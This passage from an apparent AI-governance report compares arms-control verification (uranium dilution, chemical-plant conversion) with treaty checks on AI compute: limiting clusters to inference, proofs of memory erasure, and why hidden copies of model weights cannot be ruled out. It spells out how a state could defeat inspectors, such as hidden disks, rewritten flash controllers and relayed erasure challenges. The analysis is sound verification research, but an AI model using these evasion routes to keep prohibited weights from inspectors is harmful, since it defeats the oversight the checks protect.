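0.044 × product = 0.90 × feed + 0.015 × blendstock

Here the feed is the weapons uranium and the blendstock is what the plant mixes in. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

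product ÷ feed = (0.90 − 0.015) ÷ (0.044 − 0.015) = 0.885 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 30.5

One tonne of weapons uranium therefore needs 29.5 tonnes of blendstock and makes about 30 tonnes of fuel. At that rate, 500 tonnes would make about 15,300 tonnes. Russia delivered about 14,400 tonnes, which fits an average enrichment of about 4.6 percent.

#### Monitoring

American monitors could make up to 24 visits a year to the four Russian plants involved. From 1999, American instruments on the pipes also measured the flow and enrichment of the feed, the blendstock and the product. If the uranium-235 in the product did not match what the other two streams supplied, the monitors would know something was wrong. Russian monitors could visit American sites to check that the fuel was not going into weapons.

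The Americans did not watch Russia dismantle any warheads. They could confirm that Russia had diluted weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, but they had to take Russia's word for where the uranium came from. This mattered fairly little for disarmament, because the dilution used up weapons-grade material whatever its source.

#### Price disputes

The agreement nearly broke down over money. The price of the fuel covered both the natural uranium used to make it and the work of enriching it. At first the American buyer, USEC, paid for the enrichment on delivery but did not pay for the natural uranium until it used or sold it. American trade restrictions made it hard for Russia to sell that uranium itself.

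In 1998 Russia suspended shipments. Congress provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from two years of deliveries, and in 1999 three Western companies signed a contract to buy much of the uranium from later deliveries. USEC, which the government had privatised in 1998, then wanted to pay less for enrichment because market prices had dropped below the contract price. In 2002 the two sides agreed on a pricing formula linked to the market.

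Russia still delivered the full amount on schedule. The sales gave it a reason to continue, but they also let a commercial dispute interrupt disarmament.

#### What it takes to undo dilution

Turning the fuel back into weapons uranium requires an enrichment plant. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), using a function of the uranium-235 fraction x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

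The effort is the quantity of product times its V, plus the quantity of waste times its V, minus the quantity of feed times its V. For one kilogram at 90 percent, made from 30.5 kilograms of fuel at 4.4 percent and leaving 29.5 kilograms of waste at 1.5 percent:

(1 × 1.76) + (29.5 × 4.06) − (30.5 × 2.81) ≈ 36 SWU

Producing weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU per kilogram if the waste is at 0.3 percent. Most of that work is already done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel, so dilution undoes less of it than the factor of 30 suggests.

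Recovering 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb, takes about 1,000 separative work units (SWU). A plant with 5,000 centrifuges that each provide 5 SWU a year could do this in about two weeks, not counting the time to rearrange the centrifuges and turn the gas into metal. A state without a plant would have to build one, which takes years and is hard to hide.

Russia had far more enrichment capacity than that. The conversion was permanent because the fuel left Russia and American reactors burned it. Russia also had little reason to want the fuel back, since it had kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium.

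### Chips that can run models but not train them

The same chips train AI models and run them, so a data centre has no separate machines for training. The equipment most specific to training is the fast network between servers, which constantly exchange updates to the model's weights during training but little more than text when they only run a model.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines whether a treaty could use this difference. The simplest step is to unplug the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and leave connections at ordinary internet speeds. Inspectors could also attach devices that limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second. Clymer thinks governments could do both securely with a year to prepare.

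The lower limit would still leave room for normal use. In late 2025 Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a month and had roughly three million H100-equivalents, or about 30,000 racks with 100 in each. That works out to about 6,000 tokens a second per rack, or about 25 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token.

The effect on training depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose that each update is 10 gigabytes and that a training run needs 10,000 of them:

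| Connection between racks | Time to send one update | Time to send 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network, 400 gigabytes a second | 0.025 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary cable, 100 megabytes a second | 100 seconds | 12 days |
| Strict limit, 100 kilobytes a second | 28 hours | 32 years |

Unplugging the fast cables would slow the run but not stop it, so a treaty that relied on restricting the network would also need the strict limit.

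Even the strict limit has no effect inside a rack, so a single isolated rack of 100 H100s could exceed the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft in about four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same rack about 32 years. Cutting links can therefore prevent the largest training runs while still letting the chips run models, but it can't prevent every training run that the draft would ban.

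#### A test from export controls

The United States has already tried something similar with its export rules of October 2022, which covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1. In October 2023 the United States dropped the test for connection speed, so the rules covered the H800 too.

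The H800's connections were still about half as fast as the H100's, so this restriction was much weaker than the ones Clymer considers. But the case shows that engineers can adapt their methods to a slower network.

#### What stronger limits would need

Clymer concludes that the current prototypes for restricting clusters to inference would hardly slow training. Developers can use methods that need much less communication, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, consists largely of running the model. To be confident of a substantial slowdown, Clymer would want at least one of three stronger measures:

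- proof that permitted work accounts for more than 95 percent of a site's computation or memory;
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes and reloading only the permitted model;
- checking answers so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the output could be something else.

To check that the chips are running the declared model, inspectors would record some of the questions and answers that pass through the cables, run the declared model on the same questions and compare the results. Prototypes of this check leave about 1 percent of the output unexplained, and that would need to fall to about 0.01 percent. The check also seems to require giving inspectors the weights, which a state would be reluctant to share with a rival. Researchers are working on ways to split a model so that the part inspectors receive is useless without the rest.

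Clymer at first considered it an open question whether anyone could introduce such measures quickly, but later added that proof of memory and answer checking are probably workable. With today's training methods, any of the three might delay developers by at least a year. Clymer is much less confident about a period when AI systems rapidly invent new methods, because training doesn't fundamentally need more communication than inference.

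### Firmware, licences and new users

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could prevent the chip from connecting to more than a set number of others, so that nobody would have to guard the cables. In 2021 NVIDIA tried a firmware limit to make its gaming cards less attractive to people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit roughly halved mining speed on the first card that had it. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 outsiders had defeated the version on later cards.

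Those cards were cheap consumer products, and a treaty could require better protection. But a government that wanted to remove a limit would have far more money and skill than cryptocurrency miners and could examine the chips for years in its own laboratories. Once it found a flaw, it could probably unlock every chip of the same type.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose expiring licences for new chips. These have an advantage over a fixed limit, because a state that expels the inspectors loses computing power as its licences run out. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s need 12 days for 10^26 FLOP, so a 90-day licence would leave the state time for several runs of that size, while a one-week licence would expire before the first finished. But licences that short could shut down hospitals and banks if the treaty body had a technical failure.

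A government could also leave the chips as they are and hand them to universities, weather services or hospitals. This is the closest counterpart to making medicines at Rabta. Thousands of users would complain if the service suddenly stopped, which would warn other governments, but users might not notice if the owner took back a tenth of the chips at night. Handing clusters to science can also conflict with cutting the links between their chips, because large simulations of weather or materials also need fast networks.

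### What a reversal would take

Under the Convention, some states temporarily converted weapons production plants so that they could destroy weapons there. The annex requires that restarting weapons production at such a plant take at least as long as it would at a closed and sealed plant. An AI treaty could set a similar minimum time for returning a converted data centre to prohibited use.

The times for chips in this table are rough estimates:

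| Conversion | What reversal requires | Cost | Time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | New specialised reactors, ventilation and filling machines | High | Months to years | High while inspectors have access |
| Diluted uranium | An enrichment plant | Low for a state that has one, very high otherwise | Weeks to years; impossible after a reactor burns the fuel | High at monitored plants |
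| Unplugged fast links | Cables and network switches | Low if they are in storage | Days to weeks | Low from outside; seals and cameras help |
| Bandwidth limits | Removing the devices | Very low | Hours to days | High if the devices report continuously |
| Firmware limits | A flaw or a stolen key | Uncertain | Hours to days once the state has it | Low |
| Expiring licences | A flaw or a stolen key | Uncertain | Hours to days once the state has it | Fairly high, because chips stop asking for renewals |
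| Capacity for public services | A government order | Low, apart from the lost services | Hours | High for a whole site, low for part of one |

If a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 20,000 cables between its servers, 50 technicians who each connect 20 cables an hour could reconnect it in two ten-hour days. Testing would take longer. In 2024, xAI reportedly began training on a 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first racks arrived. A state whose servers are already in place should usually need less time.

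Even 19 days would lengthen the breakout time of that 100,000-chip cluster only from 12 days to about a month. Diluting uranium causes a much longer delay. By the IAEA's estimates, it lengthens the time a state needs to make bomb parts from days to months.

A treaty could narrow this difference by classing the fast switches and cables as specialised equipment and requiring states to destroy them or send them abroad. The owner would then have to buy replacements, which might take months if the treaty body also controlled sales. But ordinary data centres and scientific computers use similar equipment, so a state could take it from those sites. Bandwidth limits serve best as an alarm, because someone could remove the limiting devices in hours but inspectors would know at once. Combining these limits with the removal of switches and cables would give other governments a warning and some time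 to act on it.

### Whether running a model is still peaceful use

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, research or medicine, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A dye factory may use an ingredient of mustard agent to make dye, but a stock of a thousand tonnes that never goes into dye would be hard to justify.

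MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on a simpler division for AI between training, which it restricts, and running existing models, which it allows. Its drafters want to stop AI progress before models can automate AI research, and they cite 2025 forecasts that models will be able to do so between 2028 and 2033. But by late 2026, models were already writing most of the code at leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research. A cluster that only runs models can therefore help produce better ones.

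A converted cluster could run thousands of AI agents. At Google's average rate of about 6,000 tokens a second per rack, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would process about 600,000 tokens a second. If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 12,000 continuously. Advanced models need more computation per token than many of the models in Google's average, so the real number might be about 2,400, a fifth as many. That is still about half of MIRI's count of researchers at the leading companies.

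Cutting cables and limiting bandwidth would not prevent AI agents from doing research, because they mostly exchange text and code. The agents would need chips for their experiments, but small experiments fit on one rack. A rack takes a little over a day to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The draft's ban on research relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers, which are less useful when software does most of the research.

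Running a capable model should therefore no longer automatically count as peaceful use. Converted chemical plants may never handle certain chemicals, and a treaty could similarly limit converted data centres to a list of permitted models. Models too weak to contribute much to AI research could be listed without conditions. Inspectors would need to know what stronger models are being used for, and owners would have to accept some checks on their users' requests. A hospital might reasonably refuse to show patients' records to foreign inspectors, so it would be better off using a weaker model where one is good enough.

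The list would have to change as people found better ways to use old models. A model that could not do useful research when the treaty began might be able to later with better tools, even if nobody had altered its weights.

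## Proving that a machine has been erased

If a treaty limits a converted data centre to a list of permitted models, the owner has to wipe all other models from its servers, and inspectors have to check the result. They learn little from a blank disk or from the wiping software, which reports only success or failure. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) point out in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that the user has to trust this report. A government that wanted to keep a model could write a program that reports success and deletes nothing.

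Cryptographers have a better method. The verifier makes the machine store so much new data that it has no room left for anything old.

### Filling the memory with random data

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed this method for small devices, such as wireless sensors, that may contain malicious software. It has four steps:

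1. The verifier generates random data exactly as large as the device's writable memory.
2. The device receives the data and writes it over everything it has stored.
3. The last part of the data, at least 128 bits long, serves as a key. With this key the device calculates a short digest of all the rest and sends it back.
4. The verifier has kept a copy of the data, so it calculates the same digest and compares the two.

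Nobody can compress random data, so a device that has kept an old file has no room for some of the new data. Without that data, it cannot calculate the digest.

In the simplest version, the device sends all the data back, which is secure but slow. An ordinary hash would be much shorter, but the device could compute it without storing all the data, by updating the hash as each piece arrived and then discarding the piece. Using a hash that depends on a key prevents this, provided the device receives the key only after all the data.

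A toy rule shows why. Suppose the memory holds four numbers between 0 and 100. The verifier sends 31, 8, 77 and 50, followed by the key, 6. The device multiplies the first number by 6, the second by 6², the third by 6³ and the fourth by 6⁴. It adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101:

(31 × 6) + (8 × 36) + (77 × 216) + (50 × 1,296) = 81,906, which leaves 96

The device has to store all four numbers unless it knows the key from the start, in which case it could keep a running remainder (85, 70, 37, 96) and never store more than one number. If an old file occupies the third place, the device has lost the 77 and has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right digest. With a real digest of 128 bits or more, the chance is negligible.

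Perito and Tsudik tried the method on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. The data took about 59 seconds to arrive, and the fastest digest took another 28 seconds to compute. The verifier can save time by asking for a digest of only some blocks, chosen at random. In their example, a device keeps old data in 1 percent of its 5,120 blocks, and the verifier checks 512. They put the chance of detecting the old data at 99.94 percent, though their formula gives about 99.4 percent.

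### Known hardware and no outside help

The method assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that the attacker is a program that cannot alter the hardware. Under a treaty, the attacker might be the government that owns the machine. Its engineers could fill all the declared memory correctly and keep a model on a hidden disk they had added. Perito and Tsudik accept that no software check of this kind can work against someone who modifies the hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to open each server and list every component that can store data.

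Inspectors would also have to cut the server off from other computers. Otherwise it could forward the random data to another computer, keep its old files and send back the digest that the other computer calculated. For wireless sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio. Trujillo-Rasua objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some frequencies. Inspectors can at least unplug a server's cables, and a metal enclosure would block hidden radio links.

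Trujillo-Rasua also proved that some such restriction is necessary. Under standard assumptions, no protocol works if the accomplice can be right next to the verifier, but a secure one exists if the accomplice has to stay beyond some minimum distance, however small.

### Puzzles and response times

Sending as much data as the memory can hold is slow, so later designs let the machine generate the data itself. *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) constructs functions that a machine can calculate only if it has enough free memory. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates a long series of labels. Each label is a hash of its own position and several earlier labels. The labels form a graph, with arrows from each label to the later ones that depend on it. In a well-chosen graph, a machine that has discarded labels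 to save space must recalculate long chains of them to answer a question from the verifier.

However, the calculation time grows with the square of the memory. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) presents a much faster method, but it provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. If a server with 32 TB of storage passed this test, the result would not rule out 31 TB of old files.

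*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) adds a time limit. The machine first fills its memory, either with labels or with random data from the verifier. The verifier then requests the contents of randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer. An honest machine only has to look the block up, but one that has discarded it must recalculate it or get it from an accomplice, and either should take too long.

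If a cheating machine lacks a share *f* of the data, its chance of surviving *r* questions is roughly:

(1 − *f*)^*r*

For a machine that lacks 10 percent, 66 questions bring this below one in a thousand.

The questions have to be independent of one another. Trujillo-Rasua also proposed a protocol with timed questions, but Bursuc and colleagues found a way to cheat it. Each question ruled out some later ones, so a machine could discard answers it would no longer need.

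As in the location check for chips, a reply within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. Timing can therefore rule out help from another computer far away, but not from one in the next room, so inspectors at a data centre would still have to find and unplug the local connections.

### Tests on three microcontrollers

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven protocols on three cheap Texas Instruments chips of the kind that control household gadgets. A laptop about a metre away acted as verifier and communicated with them over Bluetooth. Besides the designs above, they tested a 2015 variant of the original protocol by Karame and Li. The table gives the total time in seconds, using the fastest hash function for each case:

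| Protocol | Share of memory erased | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, but without a formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | All, but without a formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
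| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best on all three devices. The CC2652 has the fastest processor, but its newer version of Bluetooth handles each message more slowly, so protocols that send a lot of data did badly on it. The design by Dziembowski and colleagues did well despite its poor theoretical speed, because 8 KB is so little memory.

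Only the three protocols by Bursuc and colleagues work without isolating the device. With 71 timed questions, slightly more than the simple formula gives, a device that has overwritten less than 90 percent of 8 KB has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing. Gil-Pons and colleagues considered it inefficient to guarantee 99 percent on such chips, since that would take hundreds of questions.

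The tests measured speed and did not check how thoroughly the protocols erase memory. The chips have between 138 and 440 KB of memory, and each run overwrote only a small, fixed part of it. The protocols also aim only to remove malicious software, so they do not rule out a forensic laboratory recovering erased data.

### From kilobytes to petabytes

The designers had tiny devices in mind, so the following calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem in a data centre. Filling one petabyte (PB) of storage, or 1,000 TB, with random data sent over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes 8 × 10^15 ÷ 10^11 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

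If a machine has 1,000 TB of storage, a guarantee that 90 percent of it has been erased leaves 100 TB unaccounted for, enough for a hundred models of 1 TB each. To rule out a single model of that size, the verifier needs a guarantee of more than 99.9 percent. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 60 GB, so ruling it out requires more than 99.994 percent.

More questions can provide this. The table uses the simple formula and assumes one question per millisecond:

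| Old data kept in 1 PB | Share of the memory | Questions for a 99.9% chance of detection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TB | 10% | 66 | 0.07 seconds |
| 10 TB | 1% | 688 | 0.7 seconds |
| 1 TB | 0.1% | 6,905 | 7 seconds |
| 60 GB | 0.006% | about 115,000 | 2 minutes |

The formal proof gives a weaker guarantee than the formula. For the version with random data, Bursuc and colleagues have to allow a cheat about one bit of memory per block. With 256-bit blocks, this comes to 0.4 percent of the memory, or nearly 4 TB in a petabyte, so the proof could not rule out a hidden 1 TB model after any practical number of questions. Blocks of 4 KB would reduce the allowance to about 30 GB.

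Most of the time therefore goes into filling the memory, and the questions add little. The method by Dziembowski and colleagues would be infeasible for a petabyte. That is 125 billion times as large as 8 KB, so the calculation would grow by a factor of about 10^22.

#### A trial on AI hardware

In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes its attempt to adapt the graph method of Bursuc and colleagues to servers with NVIDIA's H200 chips. The company estimates that a full rack contains about 500 TB of memory and storage, so the petabyte above would be only about two racks.

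The engineers had to make every missing label slow to recalculate. Their processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, the time they allowed for an answer, so they used graphs in which replacing a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. But a graph like this also needs many intermediate labels that the machine later discards. Filling 130 gigabytes with one large graph would have taken 61 hours, because the machine would have had to calculate about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold. So the engineers split the memory into pieces, gave each piece a smaller graph, and had the machine fill many pieces at once.

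From these tests they estimate that a server unit with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Cutting the power for an hour, as the NSA's manual allows, may work just as well for everything except the disks, and inspectors could watch a meter to confirm that the power was off. The 43-minute process is far too slow for Clymer's proposal for keeping clusters from training, which involves wiping servers every few minutes.

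Disks take much longer. The engineers tested a 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second over the whole disk. At that rate, the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours to overwrite, although writing to several disks at once might shorten this.

All the memory must be full at the same moment, because if inspectors wiped one disk after another, the owner could move a model from disk to disk ahead of them. The same applies to servers that share a network, and the network switches have some memory too. Part of each machine's memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the software that does the wiping. Amodo Design expects to get this part below one gigabyte. That is too little for a large model, but a thousand connected servers could have almost a terabyte of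 unwiped memory in total.

### Old data in flash disks

Most fast disks in data centres use flash memory, and a flash disk has more capacity than the computer can access. *Security of IoT Device* (Ahn and Lee, 2022) explains why old data survives in that extra space. Flash cannot overwrite data in place, so when a computer changes a file, the disk's controller writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old one as invalid. The controller also moves data to spread wear evenly. Old blocks often end up in a spare area that the computer cannot reach, but someone who takes over the controller can read them.

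Computers can send a command called TRIM that tells the disk which data it no longer needs to keep. But erasing blocks wears them out and uses power, so manufacturers tend to design disks to erase them rarely, and the old data may remain for a long time.

A disk's spare flash weakens an erasure proof. Suppose a disk sold as 1 TB contains 1.07 TB of flash. Random data can fill the whole terabyte that the computer can access, and the disk will return the correct data for every query, while 70 GB of old data stays in the spare area. On an ordinary disk, that old data would be an accidental mixture of fragments, but a government that rewrote the controller's software could choose what to keep, and 70 GB is enough for the 120-billion-parameter model above.

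Ahn and Lee propose comparing the contents of the spare blocks, bit by bit, with the data that should have been erased. The disk passes if so many bits differ that error correction could not restore the original. This suits an owner who wants to be sure that personal data is gone. But an inspector would need a copy of the model's weights to make the comparison, and would have to trust the controller to show every block.

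#### Shredding the disks

Physically destroying a disk avoids the problem because it destroys the spare area too. It also works regardless of what the disk contained, so inspectors do not need to see any weights. Disks are cheap compared with AI chips, so a treaty could reasonably require owners to replace every disk in a server that had held a prohibited model.

Fragment size matters less for weights than for documents. At 15 gigabits per square millimetre, a plausible density for recent flash chips, a fragment two millimetres square would hold up to 7.5 GB, which could include thousands of readable documents. A 1 TB model would be spread over at least 130 such fragments. Anyone trying to recover the model would have to find them in the debris, read them with laboratory equipment and put them in order, and any missing fragment would leave a gap in the weights. Inspectors could make recovery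 harder by mixing the debris from many disks and taking it away.

### Destroying the key

Shredding is impractical when the owner doesn't know which disks hold the data. In *Policy-based Secure Deletion* (2013), Cachin, Haralambiev and colleagues note that data now passes through many layers of software before it reaches a physical disk, and that cloud systems usually have no way of erasing every trace. Engineers therefore often encrypt the data from the start, so that they can later delete it by destroying the key, which makes the encrypted file useless.

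*MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing what AI assistants remember about their users, gives every document or conversation its own key for this reason. The paper describes physical deletion in the cloud as nearly impossible to verify. *Lethe* (2023) describes a similar system that works on any kind of storage, as long as there is a small, fixed area the owner can erase securely.

Encrypting the data and then deleting only the key reduces what must be erased from terabytes to the 32 bytes of a typical key. This helps an owner who wants the data gone, but it makes an inspector's job harder because anyone can copy 32 bytes onto a slip of paper. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020), which describes a scheme that requires destroying keys that control digital money, acknowledges that one party generally cannot prove to another that it has deleted a key.

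Their solution is to give a separate key to each party that wants assurance, and to require all the keys to decrypt the data. Each party then destroys its own key and does not have to trust the others. They also suggest keeping keys on cheap devices and destroying the devices after use. Two rival governments could encrypt a model's weights this way, and the file would stay unreadable as long as at least one of them had really destroyed its key. But the government that trained the model had the unencrypted weights first and could have kept a copy. The method would be convincing only if the chips had encrypted the weights throughout training, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for future hardware.

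### Checking that GPU memory stays full

An erasure proof applies only to a single moment. Once inspectors reconnect the server, its owner can load another model within minutes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests signals that might show what a GPU is doing over a longer period, even if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer.

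One of their tests checks whether a block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier loads the data in advance. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart in the experiments, it sends new random numbers and asks for a hash that combines them with data from many scattered places in the block. If the owner has moved the block elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch the data over a slower connection, and the hash will arrive late.

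An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory and reads it at roughly 3,350 GB a second, while its link to the rest of the computer carries about 64 GB a second. Reading a 75 GB block once would take about 0.02 seconds from the GPU's own memory and 1.2 seconds over the link. While the block is in the GPU's memory, only 5 GB is free for anything else.

The researchers also gave GPUs a series of hash puzzles and timed the answers. A language model using 9 GB of memory on the same chip slowed the answers more than one using 2 GB, so the timing reflects other work. The researchers describe all these signals as heuristic indicators, not proofs. For instance, small rounding differences in a GPU's calculations can reveal its type but not which individual chip did the work, so a second GPU of the same type could answer in its place. The memory test also leaves little room for useful work, so it best suits chips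 that are supposed to be idle, which inspectors could more simply unplug.

### One known, isolated server

For a single server that inspectors may open, physical measures do most of the work. A thorough procedure might be:

1. Inspectors list every part that can store data, including network cards and the small chips that manage the server, and compare it with an identical machine from another source.
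2. They unplug all network cables and put the server in a shielded room.
3. The owner removes the disks and shreds them while the inspectors watch.
4. The server stays without power for an hour, after the inspectors have checked it for batteries.
5. The owner fits new disks and starts the server from software that both sides have examined. The inspectors then run an erasure proof on the main memory and the GPU memory.

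After this, inspectors could be nearly certain that none of the listed parts still held a large model. If the owner insisted on keeping the disks, an erasure proof alone would give less assurance, because flash storage has spare areas.

In either case, the weakest point is the list of parts. The mathematics can make the chance of cheating as small as the inspectors like, but only for memory they know about, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Inspectors could X-ray a few suspicious servers for hidden memory, but X-raying every server in a large data centre would be slow. None of these checks would reveal copies that a server had sent to other machines before inspectors unplugged it.

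## Proving that no copy of a model remains

Suppose a government shreds every disk in a data centre in front of foreign inspectors, destroying all the declared copies of a prohibited model. An engineer may have copied the weights onto a portable disk a week earlier and taken it to a farmhouse. The inspectors could not find this out by examining the servers, because every bit on them would be the same whether or not the engineer had made a copy.

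### Why the original shows no trace

The argument has four steps:

1. Copying an ordinary file can leave the original exactly as it was.
2. The result of a test on a machine depends only on what the machine contains and how it responds.
3. A machine whose files someone has copied elsewhere can therefore pass any test as easily as one whose files nobody has copied.
4. So no test of the machines that inspectors see can exclude a copy on a machine that they do not see.

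Computers often log who opened a file, but the owner controls the log and can alter it.

Cryptographers treat it as settled that someone who holds data cannot prove they have deleted every copy. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, observe that a company storing someone's data cannot prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying is undetectable. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the holder deleted one copy.

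The argument leaves room for evidence from other places. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has hidden a copy. A perfect erasure proof on the declared servers leaves that figure at 20 percent, since a cheat would pass too. Now suppose they search elsewhere, in a way that would find a hidden copy 30 percent of the time, and find nothing. The chance of a hidden copy falls to:

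(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent

To bring it down to 1 percent, the search would have to be good enough to find 96 percent of hidden copies.

### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics offers a way around the first step, because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually disturbs it. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) compare their method to a locked safe. If Alice lends Bob the safe without the key and he returns it, she knows that he can never read what is inside, even if he later finds the key. Bob could copy an ordinary encrypted file before returning it, but he cannot copy the quantum version.

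The method uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two encodings. Anyone who measures it in the right encoding gets the correct bit, while measuring it in the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the original value. In simplified form:

1. Alice prepares a long row of qubits that carry random bits. She picks an encoding for each at random and keeps her choices secret.
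2. She hashes the bits in the first encoding to make a mask, scrambles her message with it, and sends Bob the scrambled message and the qubits.
3. If Bob is to read the message, Alice tells him which qubits to measure in the first encoding, and he reconstructs the mask.
4. If he is to delete it, he measures every qubit in the second encoding and sends her the results. This destroys the bits that made up the mask.
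5. Alice checks his results for the qubits that really were in the second encoding.

Suppose Bob cheats by measuring every qubit in the first encoding, to save the mask. His results for the check qubits are then random, so he passes once in 256 attempts with 8 check qubits, and about once in 10^30 with 100. He could instead measure only a few qubits this way and hope to pass. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf found that in their own, simpler protocol, a server could read one bit of the message and still usually pass. Broadbent and Islam's hash prevents this, because knowing a few of the bits reveals almost nothing about the mask.

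The method does not help with model weights that already exist as ordinary files. It protects Alice, who has the message, from Bob, who has never seen it unscrambled. Under a treaty, the government that trained the model is in Alice's position and has had the weights all along. Bob must also produce his certificate before he learns the key because, as Broadbent and Islam note, someone with both the key and the qubits could read the message and still give a convincing proof of deletion. A government that has run a model has necessarily had its weights in readable form, because today's AI chips calculate with ordinary numbers.

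Certified deletion might one day suit a state that stores an encrypted model with another state. But Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs more than one qubit for each bit of the message, so a 1 TB model would take over eight trillion qubits, which the second state would have to keep undisturbed until deletion. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes progress on letting customers without quantum equipment order such deletions, but a quantum server still has to hold the data. Many schemes can convert the data into an ordinary encrypted file so that the customer can get it back. Anyone who keeps that file can then read it if the key leaks.

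### Twenty copies

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". A state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

One reason is that training itself makes many copies. Developers usually train several instances of a model side by side on different chips, and the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots it can restart from after a fault. If each instance occupies 100 chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips holds 100 instances. Saving a checkpoint every hour for 30 days would add another 720 copies, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

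Barnett's other main reason is that the developer is best placed to keep a copy. Security measures at AI companies mostly guard against outsiders, but the developer owns the building, employs the staff and knows the system better than any inspector. Barnett therefore wants a developer that has trained a dangerous model to stay under surveillance, including monitoring of what its chips run, and warns that even this may come too late if the weights are already elsewhere.

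A simple model shows how quickly the odds get worse. If there are *n* copies, and inspectors find each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they find them all is *p*^*n*:

| Copies | Each found with probability 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

If a model has 20 copies and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have only a 36 percent chance of finding them all. To raise that to 95 percent, they would need about a 99.7 percent chance of finding each copy.

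In practice, inspectors' chances of finding each copy are neither independent nor equal. An informant who knows where every copy is could expose all 20 at once. But a deliberately hidden copy is much harder to find than a forgotten checkpoint. If inspectors find each of 19 ordinary copies with probability 0.999 and the hidden one with probability 0.3, their chance of finding all 20 is 29 percent, and almost all of the risk comes from the hidden copy. Inspectors also do not know how many copies exist, so after finding 19 they cannot tell whether there was a twentieth.

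### Comparing a hidden copy with hidden nerve agent

A state that hides 1 percent of a 40,000-tonne chemical stockpile commits a serious violation, but it keeps only 400 tonnes and loses the other 99 percent of its arsenal. If it hides one of 100 copies of a model, however, it loses only some disks, because it can make more copies from the one it kept. Doubling the number of copies seven times would produce more than 100 and might take a day.

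One could reply that nobody ever proved that chemical weapons declarations were complete either, as the doubts about Syria's and Russia's show. The Chemical Weapons Convention was still worth having, so perhaps an AI treaty would be too, even with some doubt about whether copies remain.

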